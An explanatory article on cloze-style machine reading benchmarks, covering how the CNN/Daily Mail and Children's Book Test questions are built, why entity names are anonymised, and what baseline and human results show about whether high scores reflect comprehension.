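# Cloze benchmarks built from news highlights and children's books: how they are made and whether they measure text comprehension

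## What is a cloze question, and what would it take for one to test comprehension?

A cloze question is a sentence with a missing word or phrase that the test-taker has to restore. Teachers have set such questions for schoolchildren and language learners since the 1950s. In 2015, two groups of artificial-intelligence researchers began using them, hundreds of thousands at a time, to test whether computer programs can understand a text. Their two collections, the CNN/Daily Mail benchmark and the Children's Book Test, soon became popular benchmarks, which are shared tests that researchers use to compare their programs. Almost from the start, researchers have disagreed about what a high score on them shows.

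A small example of the kind:

> Dana Wood lent her bicycle to Omar Reyes on Monday. He rode it to the lake, and a thief took it while he swam.
>
> _____ lost a borrowed bicycle at the lake.

The text that comes with the question is the *passage*. Here it is two sentences long; in the real benchmarks it is a news article or twenty sentences of a story. The sentence with the blank is the *query*. The test-taker usually chooses from a list of possible answers, the *candidate set*, which here might hold just the two names. A person who picks Omar Reyes has probably worked out that "he" is Omar, that a lent bicycle is a borrowed one, and that theft is a way of losing things. But tossing a coin to choose between the names would also give the right answer half the time. A simple method like this is a *baseline*, and its score shows how well one can do without the skill being tested. If the coin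 gets 50% and an elaborate program gets 55%, the program's score is very little evidence of comprehension.

### Taylor's procedure

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure and its name at the University of Illinois in 1953. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, a review by Špetla and Foltýnek (2026), recounts that he took the word from "closure", the term in Gestalt psychology for the way people mentally complete an unfinished shape. *The Cloze Procedure as a Testing and Teaching Device* (Gibbs, 1976) gives the usual illustration, a broken circle that people see as whole. Taylor thought that a reader who fills a gap in a sentence does something similar with language.

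Taylor wanted to measure readability, or how easy a text is to read. Publishers and teachers already had formulas for this, based on features such as sentence length and the proportion of short words. Taylor instead removed words from a text at regular intervals, gave copies to a group of people, and counted how many words they restored. *An Inquiry into Possible Application of "Cloze-Procedure"* (Haas, 1960) gives the rules: the tester normally removes every fifth word, makes all blanks the same length so that the length gives no clue to the missing word, uses a text with at least fifty blanks, and gives a point only for the exact original word. The results agreed with the formulas on ordinary prose, but not on a passage by the experimental writer Gertrude Stein. Two standard formulas rated the passage easy, while Taylor's procedure rated it hard because her style is so difficult to predict.

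To guess a missing word, a person draws on grammar, vocabulary, attention, general knowledge and what they have learned from the rest of the text. Taylor described the cloze procedure as "throwing all potential readability influences in a pot" and sampling what came out, which seems fine for ranking texts by difficulty. In 1956 he also used the procedure to assess readers. McKamey (2006), in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, quotes his reasoning that if "readable" means "understandable", then scores that measure readability should measure comprehension too. Researchers who test people have argued over this inference for decades. Mixing these influences is a problem for a comprehension test, since one would like to know which of them produced the score.

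The cloze questions of 2015 also differ from Taylor's in layout. Taylor put blanks in the text being studied, with no separate passage, and people had to come up with the missing words themselves. The 2015 questions pair an intact passage with a query containing one blank, and they supply candidate answers. Their makers also chose which kinds of word to remove, whereas Taylor removed words at regular intervals.

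### Why researchers turned to it in 2015

Before 2015, people who wanted to test machine reading mostly wrote the questions by hand. For *MCTest*, for example, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) at Microsoft Research paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write 660 short stories for young children, each with four multiple-choice questions. In one story, a turtle called James pulls all the pudding off the shelves of a grocery store, orders fifteen bags of fries and goes home without paying.

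The stories are fiction, so that the answers are found only in the story, and they use vocabulary that a seven-year-old is likely to know. At least two of the four questions had to require information from more than one sentence of the story, so that a program could not answer every question by matching words.

Richardson and colleagues wrote a baseline that only matches words, to see how far that would go. For each of the four answers, it pools the words of the question and the answer and slides a window of that many words along the story. At each position it adds up the weights of the matching words. A word that occurs C times in the story has the weight log(1 + 1/C), so rare words count for more. The answer's score is the highest sum at any position, minus a penalty that grows with the distance in the story between the question's words and the answer's words. The program picks the answer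 with the highest score. This method suits "What did James pull off of the shelves in the grocery store?" because the story has "pudding off the shelves" in it. It suits "What did James do after he ordered the fries?" much less, because the right answer is "went home without paying" and the story has "He didn't pay, and instead headed home."

On the larger part of MCTest, which has 500 stories, the baseline got about 58% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing and about 97% for the people who checked the questions. More surprisingly, it still got 55.5%, more than twice the chance score, on questions whose writers had marked them as needing several sentences, even though those questions were written specifically to defeat word matching. The baseline was still far behind human readers, and MCTest was a decent test.

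It was too small for the programs researchers most wanted to try, which were neural networks. Of its 660 stories, 370 were for training, which makes 1,480 questions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, often millions, rather than on rules someone wrote. Its makers give it an example, compare its output with the right answer, shift each value slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeat this over many examples. With 1,480 examples and far more adjustable values, a network can easily end up reproducing the training answers while being useless on new questions. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, say that this scarcity of hand-labelled examples had kept researchers from training such programs to read.

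Writing more questions was possible, but it took time and money. MCTest cost about four dollars a story, or a dollar a question, and its makers expected their method to scale easily to 5,000 stories. Other researchers used programs to generate stories from templates, which gives unlimited questions about a very small artificial world. Cloze questions were a cheaper way to use real text. A program can blank out a word in any sentence, and that word is the correct answer, so nobody has to write the question or mark it.

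Two groups built cloze benchmarks from existing text. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015), from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, introduced the CNN/Daily Mail benchmark. Its passages are news articles, and its queries come from the highlights, the short summary points that the two websites print with each article. Codes replace all the names. *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015), from Facebook AI Research, introduced the Children's Book Test (CBT), made from old storybooks. Each passage is twenty sentences, and the query is the next sentence with one word removed. The news benchmark has about 1.26 million training questions and the storybook one about 670,000. At MCTest's price, the news questions alone would have cost well over a million dollars.

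Kaushik and Lipton (2018) point out in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* that when a program makes the questions, a benchmark can be published and used in dozens of other studies without anyone closely examining what the questions require. The people who wrote MCTest's questions were at least told to aim at comprehension. When a program makes questions by deleting names from sentences, researchers have to check afterwards whether they test comprehension.

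### Three conditions

For a score on a cloze benchmark to count as evidence of comprehension, at least these things should hold:

1. The answer depends on the passage.
2. Finding it takes more than local matching, which means comparing the few words around the blank with the few words around each candidate.
3. The score does not come from knowledge or memory that the test-taker brought along.

To test comprehension, a query must depend on the passage, but a query often gives away much of its answer by itself. Taylor's own illustration was "Chickens cackle and _____ quack", and nearly everyone supplies "ducks" without reading anything else. Similarly, if a query for the bicycle story were "A thief took the bicycle while Omar swam in the _____", with *Monday*, *thief*, *bicycle* and *lake* as candidates, a reader could choose *lake* without the story. A *language model*, a program trained to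 predict words from the words before or around them, is especially good at this kind of guess.

Kaushik and Lipton recommend comparing the full program with two baselines. A *question-only baseline* is trained and tested with the passage replaced by uninformative material, and a *passage-only baseline* is trained and tested with the query replaced instead. A program can sometimes answer without seeing the question because, if an article is mostly about one person, that person's name is a decent guess for any blank. When either baseline scores close to the full program, there is little reason to believe that the full program is combining the passage and query. Kaushik and Lipton also recommend checking how much of the passage matters, since a benchmark that appears to test following a story through twenty sentences may require only the last one.

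A question can depend completely on the passage and still be very easy. Suppose the query is "_____ lent her bicycle to Omar Reyes". A reader needs the story to know who lent it, but a program with no notion of lending can answer by finding a name followed by "lent her bicycle". Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in the news benchmark. One program that Hill and colleagues had tried on it did well even though it compared only the five words centred on the blank with the five words centred on each candidate. It is harder to say how much more than local matching a question should require. The original query about the borrowed bicycle requires a link from "lent" to "borrowed", but a program that has learned which words tend to replace each other could make that link while looking at only a sentence or two. I would expect questions to differ by degree in how far they go beyond plain matching,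 with no sharp line.

Whether a cloze question tests comprehension depends partly on what the test-taker already knows. Hermann and colleagues give the headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". A language model trained on the *Daily Mail* would fill in "cancer" whatever the article said, because the newspaper so often writes about beating cancer. Hermann and colleagues hid the names in their benchmark for this reason. A program may also answer from memory. The storybooks in the Children's Book Test are free to download, so a program trained on a large amount of internet text may have already seen the missing word in its original sentence.

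Hill and colleagues rejected the strict form of this condition. They deliberately left the names in their storybooks visible, hoping to reward programs that combine background knowledge with the passage. This is reasonable, since people read that way too. For example, the bicycle story never states that when a thief takes something, its user has lost it. A sensible version of the condition would allow knowledge that helps interpret the passage and rule out knowledge that makes the passage unnecessary. In practice, these kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, and the two benchmarks err in opposite directions.

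Researchers disagree on whether a high score on a benchmark that met all three conditions would be enough to show comprehension. In 2013 Christopher Burges, who helped create MCTest, proposed a definition based only on a machine's answers, regardless of how it reaches them. A machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers can answer correctly, the machine can give an answer that those speakers would accept. This standard is more demanding than it looks because it covers every such question. A cloze benchmark has only one kind of question, and replacing a name with a blank is a poor way to ask what Dana is likely to say when Omar comes back on foot.

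In *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021) argue that human-level accuracy cannot by itself prove comprehension. They borrow from the psychology of human reading a distinction between a text's words and grammar, its separate statements and the links between neighbouring ones, and the "situation model", a coherent picture of what is going on that also draws on what the reader already knows. They define comprehension as building a situation model, and they think most existing tests barely test for this. They do not insist that a program read the way people do, but they ask for questions without shortcuts and some check on the process behind the answers.

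The main question is whether comprehension consists in giving good answers to enough well-made questions, or whether such answers are only evidence of something else happening inside the reader or program. The three conditions matter on both views, because a program that scores well by using a shortcut may fail on questions where the shortcut is missing.

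## How are news highlights turned into questions, and why are the names hidden?

A CNN or *Daily Mail* article usually has three to five highlights, each covering part of the story. Journalists write them afresh instead of copying sentences from the article, so Hermann and colleagues hoped that a program could not find the missing name just by looking up the same sentence in the passage. However, the wording of a highlight is sometimes very close to the article's.

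### From article to question

The procedure is automatic from start to finish:

1. Collect articles from both websites, with their highlights. The CNN articles begin in April 2007 and the *Daily Mail* articles in June 2010, and both sets run to the end of April 2015.
2. Run software that finds the named entities, meaning the people, places, organisations and other things that have names.
3. Run a coreference system, a program that works out which expressions refer to the same thing, so that "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" count as one entity.
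4. Take a highlight and replace one entity with a blank. The highlight is now the query and the missing entity is its answer. Then put that entity back and blank out the next one, so that a highlight with two names gives two queries.
5. Drop every query whose answer does not occur in the article, and every article longer than 2,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks).
6. Replace each entity in the article and the query with a code such as ent212. Every mention that the coreference system has grouped together gets the same code.
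7. Shuffle the codes each time a program loads the example.

Step 5 is necessary because a highlight may contain a name that the article never uses, and a reader could not recover that name from the article.

The result is a very large collection, which Hermann and colleagues divided by date:

| Part | Articles from | CNN queries | *Daily Mail* queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | up to February 2015 | 380,298 | 879,450 |
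| Validation | March 2015 | 3,924 | 64,835 |
| Test | April 2015 | 3,198 | 53,182 |

Researchers use the validation part to choose between versions of a program, and the test part only for the final score. Dividing by date keeps most coverage of an event in one part. With a random division, a program could train on Tuesday's report of a court case and be tested on Wednesday's.

The training queries come from about 90,000 CNN articles and 197,000 *Daily Mail* articles, a little over four queries per article. An average article has about 26 entities and is roughly 760 tokens long at CNN and 810 at the *Daily Mail*. The queries are 12 to 14 tokens long.

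Hermann and colleagues released a script, *rc data*, that rebuilds the questions from archived copies of the web pages. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University also put processed copies online, which help when the web archive is partly down. Each question file contains the article's web address, the coded passage, the query, the answer and a key that links the codes to the names. The codes in a file are fixed, so anyone who wants the shuffling in step 7 has to do it themselves.

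### A worked example

One of the articles is about Jeremy Clarkson, who presented the BBC's car programme *Top Gear*. It opens with the news that a BBC producer whom Clarkson had allegedly struck will not press charges. The second sentence reports that the BBC dropped Clarkson after an internal investigation, which found that he had attacked "producer Oisin Tymon". One highlight gives this query, with X for the blank:

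> Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says.

The answer is Oisin Tymon. Anonymisation then replaces the names as follows:

| Original | Code |
| --- | --- |
| BBC | ent381 |
| Jeremy Clarkson, Clarkson | ent212 |
| Top Gear | ent153 |
| British | ent180 |
| Oisin Tymon | ent193 |

The program now gets a lower-case article about "the ent381 producer allegedly struck by ent212", and the query becomes "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says". The correct answer is ent193.

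To answer by understanding, a reader has to see that the unnamed producer in the first sentence is the one named in the second. A comprehension test ought to require this kind of link between sentences. But a program can get the answer much more simply, by comparing single words. The query has "producer" just before the blank, and in those two sentences ent193 is the only code that comes straight after "producer". This requires no information about what a lawyer is or what it means to press charges.

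### Why the names had to go

If the names were visible, anyone who had followed the Clarkson affair could answer without reading the article. The headline about a bra that helps to beat breast X is a more obvious case of the same problem. Hermann and colleagues give two more from the *Daily Mail*: "Could Saccharin help beat X?" and "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" A simple language model would fill in "cancer" here too, which they call "a very frequently cured entity" in that newspaper.

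Codes remove this shortcut, since nothing in a program's training text connects "beat breast" with ent77. The codes also need to be shuffled, because a neural network goes through its training examples many times. If Clarkson were ent212 in every article, the network could learn about ent212 just as it would about "Clarkson". Even with a different code in each article, it could learn that one particular article goes with the answer ent193. Reshuffling the codes each time the network processes an article prevents both.

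Chen and colleagues replaced the arbitrary codes with numbers assigned in order of appearance, so that the first entity in the text became entity 1 and the next entity 2. Their network trained faster and gained 0.9 points on CNN and 0.6 on the *Daily Mail*. The small gain makes sense, because the new codes carry a little information about where the article first mentions each entity.

Hiding the names does a good job of making the answer depend on the passage rather than on what the program already knows, but it does not prevent local matching. Hermann and colleagues concluded that once the names are hidden, the only strategy left is to use the passage, and that performance therefore "truly measures reading comprehension capability". The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because a program can use the passage without comprehending it, for example by picking the code that occurs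 most often in the article or by looking for a code after the word "producer".

Replacing names with markers does not always hide them, because ordinary words can give a name away. Chen and colleagues reproduce a CNN item that begins "if you feel a ripple in the force today" and mentions a new novel, a sci-fi website and the first gay character in the official ent6. Anyone who has seen *Star Wars* can work out what ent6 is. The neural networks of 2015 had learned too little about the world to make much use of such hints, but a language model trained on a large part of the internet could.

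### How the construction goes wrong

When software writes the questions, its mistakes end up in them. One article mentions both "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge". The coreference system missed that these are the same woman and gave her two codes. Most British readers would know that both names refer to her, but once the names are replaced with codes, they can't make the connection unless the article spells it out. If the sentence with the relevant information contains one code and the answer is the other, someone who understands the article perfectly will get the question wrong.

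Chen and colleagues found a similar case. In the question, a "disgusted" rapper cancels an upcoming show for ent280, while in the article a hip-hop star cancels one for ent249. Both codes stand for the SAEs, members of an American student fraternity. A reader can still guess that the rapper and the hip-hop star are the same man, but the codes make it look as if there were two shows for two groups.

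Other questions are bad even though the software made no mistake. The query "militants raid village in X" has several good answers if the article names the country, the region and the nearest town, but only the one in the journalist's highlight counts as correct. A person writing this question for a test would probably notice the problem and fix it.

Sometimes it is the hiding of the names that makes a question ambiguous. Here is another of Chen and colleagues' examples, from the items they judged too hard for people to answer with confidence:

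> pilot error and snow were reasons stated for X plane crash

In the passage, a small aircraft carrying ent5, ent6, ent7 and some further codes crashed a few miles from ent9, near ent10, ent11. Going by the wording, this is the 1959 crash that killed the musicians Buddy Holly, Ritchie Valens and J. P. Richardson, known as the Big Bopper. If so, a reader who could see the names would have a good chance of filling the blank, because people usually call it the Buddy Holly crash. With codes, the blank might be any of the passengers or one of the places. In a sample of 100 CNN items, Chen and colleagues classed a quarter as either containing coreference errors or being ambiguous or hard like this one.

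### What hiding the names costs

Hermann and colleagues thought it clear that a person could answer the Clarkson query in both versions, and they are surely right. Chen and colleagues agree that anonymisation was necessary, but they point out that it makes the task somewhat artificial and sometimes impossible for people. An article with 26 codes in it is tiring to read, and a code does not show whether it stands for a person, a country or a television programme, so the reader has to work this out from the surrounding words.

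The codes also make the task easier in one respect. Working out that "Clarkson" is Jeremy Clarkson is part of reading, but the coreference system does it before the program starts. Chen and colleagues describe this as a great help to programs, at least when the system gets it right. In the Clarkson article, though, "he", "his" and "host" remain after anonymisation, so a program still has to interpret pronouns and descriptions, which are probably harder than names.

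Hiding the names also excludes the background knowledge people normally use when they read, so Hill and colleagues left them visible in the Children's Book Test. They did hide them once, to see how much difference it made.

For this trial they used their best program, which compares the five words around the blank with the five words around each candidate. In every training and test question, they replaced the ten candidate answers with placeholders wherever they occurred and left the rest of the passage unchanged. The missing word in this benchmark can be a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition, so the trial hid verbs and prepositions too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

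| Missing word | Candidates visible | Candidates hidden | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entity | 66.6 | 58.1 | 8.5 |
| Common noun | 63.0 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| Verb | 69.0 | 47.4 | 21.6 |
| Preposition | 70.3 | 52.2 | 18.1 |

Hill and colleagues say only that the effect is fairly small for names and larger for the more grammatical kinds of word. This is probably because a verb or preposition contains a lot of information about which gaps it can fill, while a name contains very little.

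The story of Omar and the borrowed bicycle shows that hiding names removes less useful information than hiding verbs. If the query is "Omar _____ the bicycle to the lake" and the candidates are *lent*, *rode*, *took* and *swam*, a program that has learned some English will favour *rode* and may not need the story. Replacing all four verbs with codes makes this knowledge useless, so the program has to find "He ent9 it to the lake" and match it to the query. If the missing word is instead "Omar" and the candidates are "Omar" and "Dana", both names fit nearly any gap equally well, apart from what they suggest about "he" and "she", so replacing them with codes removes very little information.

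Some of the loss on names may come from hiding common nouns, which fill up the list when a passage has too few names to make ten candidates. A word like "fingers" is easy to rule out as the answer to a question about a person, but not when a code replaces it.

The 8.5 points come from one program on one benchmark and shouldn't be taken as the general value of visible names. The program was trained on 98 books and tested on five others, so it had probably never encountered most of the characters. In news, the same politicians, companies and football clubs appear in thousands of articles. A program can learn far more about "Clarkson" from old copies of the *Daily Mail* than about a schoolteacher in a novel it has not seen, so I expect visible names to help more in news.

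### Changing the names for today's language models

The problem Hermann and colleagues had with "beat breast X" is far more serious with current language models, because their training data covers much of the internet and may include both the facts in a passage and the passage itself. Several groups of researchers have therefore started changing the names again. Most use invented names instead of codes, which keeps the text readable and shows what sort of thing each name stands for.

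The most careful comparison is by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo space programme and Toyota, and wrote twelve questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text, changing every person, place, date and number. Rules keep events in the same order, ensure that the parts of a total still add up, and keep people's ages plausible. A model that answers from the passage should do equally well on the real and fictitious versions.

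All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On questions that need some reasoning and whose answers change along with the names and numbers, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Simpler questions, where the answer is stated in the text, are closer to the news benchmark. On these, the models lost about 2 to 9 points when the answer changed, although for three of them the difference was small enough to be chance.

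So familiarity helps, but the models were mostly reading. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 95.7% of all questions right on the real texts and 92.3% on the fictitious ones, where remembering the real facts didn't help. Tighidet and colleagues also checked the wrong answers. A model that ignored a fictitious text and recited a stored fact, as the language model in the cancer example does, would give the real-world answer, such as the true year of an event. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers on the reasoning questions were of this kind.

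In the study, accuracy was lowest when about half of the names and numbers were false, and it partly recovered when all of them were. A half-true text contradicts what a model has learned about the names that are still real. Software that misses some names when replacing them could therefore make a passage harder than either a fully real or a fully fictitious one.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, got a different result when they supplied the text. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model write documents about them in two versions, one with the real names and one with consistent replacements of the same type. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, for example, and because Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They then asked six models 1,200 questions that require facts from several documents,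 and scored each answer out of 100 by its word overlap with the correct one.

With no documents, the models scored about 20 on the real names and close to 0 on the invented ones, which directly measures how much they could answer from memory. When they were given the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, the advantage of the real names disappeared or reversed. Gu and colleagues suggest that facts the models remember can distract them from the text.

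These two findings are less contradictory than they look. In *SynthWorlds* a language model wrote both versions, so the models tested could not have seen either in training. The real versions in *MemoReason* are the openings of well-known Wikipedia articles, which the models have almost certainly seen many times. Part of the difference of about seven points may therefore come from familiarity with the text rather than with the names. Invented names may also be slightly harder to handle, apart from any effect of memory. Tighidet and colleagues do not identify the cause.

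The effect also appears outside encyclopedia articles. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark for detecting mock politeness in dialogue, renamed the characters in 508 questions about 170 scenes without changing the dialogue or plot. Four of the five models tested scored 3.5 to 9.7 points lower, although a character's name should not affect whether a remark is sarcastic.

Codes like those of 2015 are still used, now mostly for privacy. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced each name with a label and a number, so that London becomes "location 1" throughout a text, and tested five somewhat older models on eleven benchmarks. Scores fell by less than five points on several benchmarks, but by 22 to 47 points on RGB, where the model has to answer from documents supplied with the question. They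 attribute this larger drop to the task's dependence on specific names. Another possible cause is that their software misses some names (it finds a little over 91% of them). If a name is replaced in the question but not in the document, the model may be unable to match the two, much as with the Duchess of Cambridge. They also found that distinct codes work far better than using the same blank marker for every name, which supports the choice Hermann and colleagues made.

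Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took the idea further. They trained small language models from scratch on text in which codes replace the names, including the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, and compared them with identical models trained on the ordinary text. Without a passage, the models trained on codes could answer almost no factual questions. With a passage, they did better than the ordinary ones. On SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, one model trained on codes got 56.7% right and its ordinary twin 49.8%. This supports the view that a model learns to make more use of the text when it cannot rely on knowledge about names, though these models are tiny by current standards and the result may not carry over to large ones. The method also has the old flaw that "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get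 different codes.

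## How are children's books turned into questions, and does the type of missing word matter?

Storybooks do not come with highlights, so Hill and colleagues used the sentence that immediately follows each passage as the query.

### From story to question

The books come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. Hill and colleagues chose books for children because their plots are clear, which should make it easier to see whether a reader is using the earlier part of the story. As with the news questions, software does the work:

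1. Assign 98 of the 108 books to training, five to validation and five to testing, so that no book supplies questions to more than one part.
2. Take 21 consecutive sentences from a chapter. The first twenty are the passage and the last is the query.
3. Run a program that labels each word with its part of speech and another that picks out the names. Both belong to the Stanford CoreNLP toolkit.
4. Remove one word from the query. It has to be a named entity, a common noun, a verb or a preposition.
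5. List ten candidates, which are the missing word and nine others from the same text, normally of the same class.

Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, gives the number of questions in each class:

| Missing word | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named entity | 108,719 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Common noun | 120,769 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Verb | 105,825 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
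| Preposition | 334,030 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 669,343 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Prepositions make up half of the training questions because English is full of them, but the test part has the same number of each class. (The Hugging Face page describes the fourth class as pronouns, which is a mistake.)

An average test passage has 445 words, about 60% of the length of a CNN article. The queries average 29 words, more than twice the length of a highlight, so the query alone gives a program more information. Some of the twenty sentences are very short. In the first example below, "Yes." and "queried Esther anxiously." each count as a sentence.

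### A good question and a bad one

Hill and colleagues illustrate the benchmark with a question from "Why Mr. Cropper Changed His Mind", a short story by Lucy Maud Montgomery. Esther Maxwell is the new teacher at a village school. The passage begins in the middle of a warning to her: Mr. Cropper opposed hiring her, he thinks that women can't keep order, and he will secretly back his two sons whatever they do in class. Mr. Baxter privately has no hope that the boys will behave, but Esther hopes for the best. The next day Mr. Cropper overtakes her on the road and drives her home. He is handsome and polite, and he asks about her work. Esther feels relieved. Then comes the query:

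> She thought that Mr. _____ had exaggerated matters a little.

The candidates are Baxter, Cropper, Esther and seven common nouns, such as "fingers", "manner" and "spite", because the passage has too few names to fill the list.

The "Mr." before the blank rules out everyone except Baxter and Cropper. To choose between them, a reader has to work out who gave the warning. The speaker is named just before the passage starts, not in it, so the reader has to infer who it is from the remark about Baxter's private doubts. The reader also has to see that Esther is relieved because Cropper's manners don't fit what she heard about him. Picking the most frequent name wrongly gives Cropper, whose name occurs four times in the passage, while Baxter's occurs once. Comparing the words next to the blank also favours Cropper, since the passage contains "that Mr. Cropper would" and the query contains "that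 Mr. _____ had".

The answer even depends on a belief of Esther's that later proves false, so a reader has to follow what she thinks at that moment, whether or not she is right about Cropper. Baxter turns out to be right in the rest of the story, which is on Project Gutenberg. Within a month, Cropper's sons have ruined discipline in the school.

Many of the questions are nowhere near as good. The example on Hugging Face comes from a fairy tale in which a king and queen are discussing whom to invite to a christening:

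> They are very kind old ladies in their way, _____ the king

The answer is "said". The list also contains "remarked", which fits just as well, and words such as "existed" and "sitting", which do not fit. "Christening" is in the list presumably because the software mistook it for a verb in "christening party". Nothing in the story helps a reader choose between "said" and "remarked", but "said" is the more common word.

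### Continuing a story and summarising an article

A highlight restates part of the article, while the next sentence of a story usually adds something new. Hill and colleagues say the news questions mostly involve paraphrase, while their own involve inference and prediction.

One of their baselines supports this. It lays the query over the passage so that the blank falls on a mention of a candidate, measures how far the query's other words are from matching words in the passage, and picks the candidate with the best fit. It got 50.9% on the CNN questions, which have about 26 candidates each, but only 39.8% on the storybook questions about names, which have ten. A highlight's wording is evidently much closer to its article than a story's next sentence is to the sentences before it.

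Hill and colleagues wanted to test language models, which researchers usually scored by how well they predict every word of a text on average. That average depends heavily on words like "of", "the" and "on" because they occur so often, although nouns and names carry most of the meaning. A model could therefore improve its average while still understanding little of the story. Scoring each type of word separately reveals this problem. Hill and colleagues hoped that the scores on names and nouns would show how useful a language model would be for translation, dialogue and answering questions. Leaving the names readable also suited this purpose, since a language model normally works with ordinary text and uses what it has learned from other text.

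Microsoft researchers had already made a similar test from the same online library in 2011, with 1,040 single-sentence questions and five choices for each. The Children's Book Test mainly adds the twenty sentences of the story that come before each question.

### What the passage adds

To test whether people need the twenty-sentence passage, Hill and colleagues gave 15 native English speakers a random 10% of the test questions in each class. Some saw only the query and the candidates, and others also saw the passage.

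They gave the same two conditions to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running record of what it has read. They trained it as a language model on the 98 training books, about 5.5 million words. To answer a question, it puts each candidate *c* into the blank at position *k* of a query of *l* words and estimates how probable the completed sentence is:

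p(q₁, …, qₖ₋₁, c, qₖ₊₁, …, qₗ)

The network picks the candidate with the highest value, so it uses the words before and after the blank. In the version with the passage, it reads all twenty sentences before the query. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Missing word | People, query only | People, with passage | Gain | LSTM, query only | LSTM, with passage | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
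| Named entity | 52.0 | 81.6 | 29.6 | 40.8 | 41.8 | 1.0 |
| Common noun | 64.4 | 81.6 | 17.2 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
| Verb | 71.6 | 82.8 | 11.2 | 81.3 | 81.8 | 0.5 |
| Preposition | 67.6 | 70.8 | 3.2 | 80.2 | 79.1 | −1.1 |

Each human percentage is based on about 250 answers, or 10% of 2,500 questions. A score p from n independent answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.5 points for 81.6% and 3.2 points for 52.0%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for each gain extends roughly 8 points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since all 2,000 answers came from 15 people and five books.

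Even so, the passage clearly helps people with names and nouns. The gain on prepositions could easily be due to chance. People made about two-fifths fewer errors on verbs when they had the passage, and the gain for verbs is not reliably smaller than the gain for nouns, since the 6-point difference is well within the margin of error. Hill and colleagues say that the wider context is unimportant for both verbs and prepositions, but their figures support this only for prepositions.

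The scores for names probably understate how much the passage matters. Someone who sees only the query about Mr. Baxter and Mr. Cropper has an even chance of being right. If every question about a name were like that one, people without the passage would score 50% by guessing, and they actually scored 52.0%. Luck probably accounts for a good part of that score, but not necessarily all of it, because other questions may leave more plausible names or give a stronger hint.

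The LSTM's four differences are all small enough to be chance, even with 2,500 questions in each class. It made practically no use of the passage it was given. Hill and colleagues suspect that it couldn't retain information over hundreds of words, a known weakness of such networks. On names and nouns, the network must be at fault, since people improved so much on the same questions. On prepositions, no reader had much to gain from the passage.

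The LSTM also beat people on prepositions, by 12.6 points when neither saw the passage and 8.3 when both did. Hill and colleagues suggest this is because several candidates are often correct and people tend to prefer a less common one. Choosing between "said" and "remarked" poses the same problem. On verbs, the LSTM was ahead only when people had no passage, perhaps because it had learned which verbs are common in old children's books. Hill and colleagues add in a footnote that the comparison might have been fairer if the volunteers had first read the 98 training books.

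### How the programs did on each class

They also tried many other programs, and the type of missing word affected the score of almost every one of them:

| Method | Named entity | Common noun | Verb | Preposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate that is commonest in the training books | 12.0 | 15.8 | 37.3 | 31.5 |
| Candidate that is commonest in the passage | 33.5 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 27.5 |
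| Sliding window, as for MCTest | 16.8 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 10.1 |
| Laying the query over the passage | 39.8 | 36.4 | 38.0 | 23.7 |
| Five-word language model | 39.0 | 54.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| The same, plus word counts from the passage | 43.9 | 57.7 | 77.2 | 67.9 |
| Embeddings, passage and query | 25.3 | 25.9 | 42.1 | 31.5 |
| Embeddings, query only | 35.1 | 40.0 | 61.4 | 53.5 |
| Embeddings, words next to the blank | 36.2 | 41.5 | 63.7 | 58.9 |
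| The same, with the position of each word | 40.2 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 67.0 |
| LSTM that also looks back at the passage | 43.6 | 58.2 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Memory network, single words | 43.1 | 56.2 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| Memory network, whole sentences | 31.8 | 30.5 | 50.2 | 32.6 |
| Memory network, five-word windows | 49.3 | 55.4 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| The same, trained to find the answer in the passage | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

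The five-word language model uses counts of short word sequences in the training books. The embedding models represent each word as a list of numbers and choose the candidate whose list best matches the lists for the input words. A memory network stores pieces of the passage and looks up those that resemble the query.

The embedding models' results show that verb and preposition questions can be answered largely from the words near the blank. Giving such a model the passage as well as the query made it worse on every type of missing word, apparently because the few hundred extra words obscured the few that mattered. Giving it only the two words on each side of the blank, with the position of each marked, made it much better. With that input it scored 73.6% on verbs and 67.0% on prepositions, about the same as people who saw the whole query. On names it scored 40.2%, compared with 52.0% for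 people.

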